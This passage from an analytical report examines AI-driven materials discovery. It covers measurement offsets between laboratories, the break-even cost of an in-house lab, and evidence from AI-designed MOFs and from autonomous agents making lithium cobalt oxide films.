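where σ is the random error in one measurement and b is the typical size of a laboratory's offset. With a random error of 2% and an offset of 10%, one measurement of each candidate gives an error of about 3% in the same laboratory and 14% in different ones. A candidate that is truly 10% better would stand out in the first case but not in the second. Repeating each measurement four times would halve the error within one laboratory and barely change the error between two. The Foundry could reduce the problem by having every laboratory measure the same reference sample, then correcting for the differences.

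Differences in how laboratories make a material are harder to correct for. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let AI agents run 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. The agents found that crystallisation began abruptly at a certain temperature and that the best films grew between 650 and 690 °C. If another laboratory followed a recipe for 670 °C on equipment whose temperature reading was wrong by 30 degrees, it would miss that range, and MIRA might record the material as bad because of the faulty reading.

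But a company that uses only its own laboratory may never notice that its thermometer is wrong. Its results would agree with each other, but its models would learn the wrong temperature and the recipe would fail at the customer's factory. Testing at a second laboratory would reveal the problem earlier. Periodic could get most of this benefit by having another laboratory check its best few materials, which would take much less outside work than CuspAI needs.

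The agents built by Takahara and colleagues may help with this too. Software for automated laboratories typically adjusts the settings to maximise a score, then returns the best samples without explaining why they worked. These agents wrote an explanation of how temperature affected the film and revised it as results came in. Another laboratory could test that explanation on its own equipment, whereas a list of the best settings might only work on the original machine.

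Cost depends mainly on volume. With a fixed cost of F a year, a company's own laboratory becomes cheaper than outside ones at

F ÷ (outside price per sample − own running cost per sample)

samples a year. If the laboratory costs $10 million a year plus $100 for each sample, and outside laboratories charge $2,000, the break-even point is about 5,300 samples a year, or 14 or 15 a day. The A-Lab's rate would exceed that if it could keep going all year.

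That calculation works for a company that makes one kind of sample. Furnaces for powders can't grow MOFs from a solvent or deposit metal films on a wafer. CuspAI works on both MOFs and chip materials, so it would need separate equipment for each and enough work to keep all of it in use. Outside laboratories are probably cheaper for most of its projects at first. CuspAI's plan to support laboratories with partners in three places could give it some of the advantages of ownership for the experiments it runs most often.

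### Materials made and measured

The best evidence for any of these companies would be a material that AI designed for a stated purpose, reported with its target value, its measured value in a laboratory and the best existing material's result under the same conditions. Some earlier results provide part of this evidence. In 2025 a group that included the chemist Omar Yaghi and Kristin Persson, now a CuspAI adviser, reported making five MOFs that AI had proposed. This is good evidence that AI can propose MOFs that chemists can make, but a MOF also has to outperform competing materials. MatterGen's oxide came fairly close to its target, which many ordinary oxides already meet.

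The work by Takahara and colleagues is strong on the laboratory side. The agents planned and ran the experiments on an automated system and produced highly crystalline films of lithium cobalt oxide. But manufacturers have used this material in batteries since the early 1990s, so the agents learned how to make a known material well and did not design a new one. CuspAI needs that skill too, because MIRA has to produce a working recipe for every candidate. The best temperatures for making the films were at least 250 degrees above what the finished transistors on a chip can generally withstand, so a wiring material that needed similar temperatures would be useless however well it conducted.

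Researchers are still publishing new generative models for MOFs with only computed results. *Coarse-to-Fine MOF Generation with Periodic U-DiT and Verifier-Guided Linker Editing* (November 2026) uses the program Zeo++ to measure the size and shape of the pores in its generated structures. It cautions that these figures "do not establish chemical stability, synthesizability or experimental performance". Pore size is a sensible first filter, but it doesn't show how strongly a MOF would bind carbon dioxide or whether it would survive in water.

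These few examples show that many candidates can drop out between computer screening and the laboratory. Discovered Materials, a start-up that raised $9 million in August to look for chip materials, tested this step with a benchmark. More than 500 candidates passed its computer screening, but a grader rated only one of their recipes plausible enough to try in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). The examples don't cover all of the year's laboratory work, and another group may have made and measured a better AI-designed material in 2026.

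One in 500 may be too low, because a bad recipe doesn't prove that a material is impossible to make, and the grader could have rejected recipes that would have worked. The rate for MOFs could also differ from the rate for chip materials. For a direct comparison, CuspAI could publish how many of the 5,000 designs it delivered to Kemira had a plausible recipe, and how many of those recipes worked.
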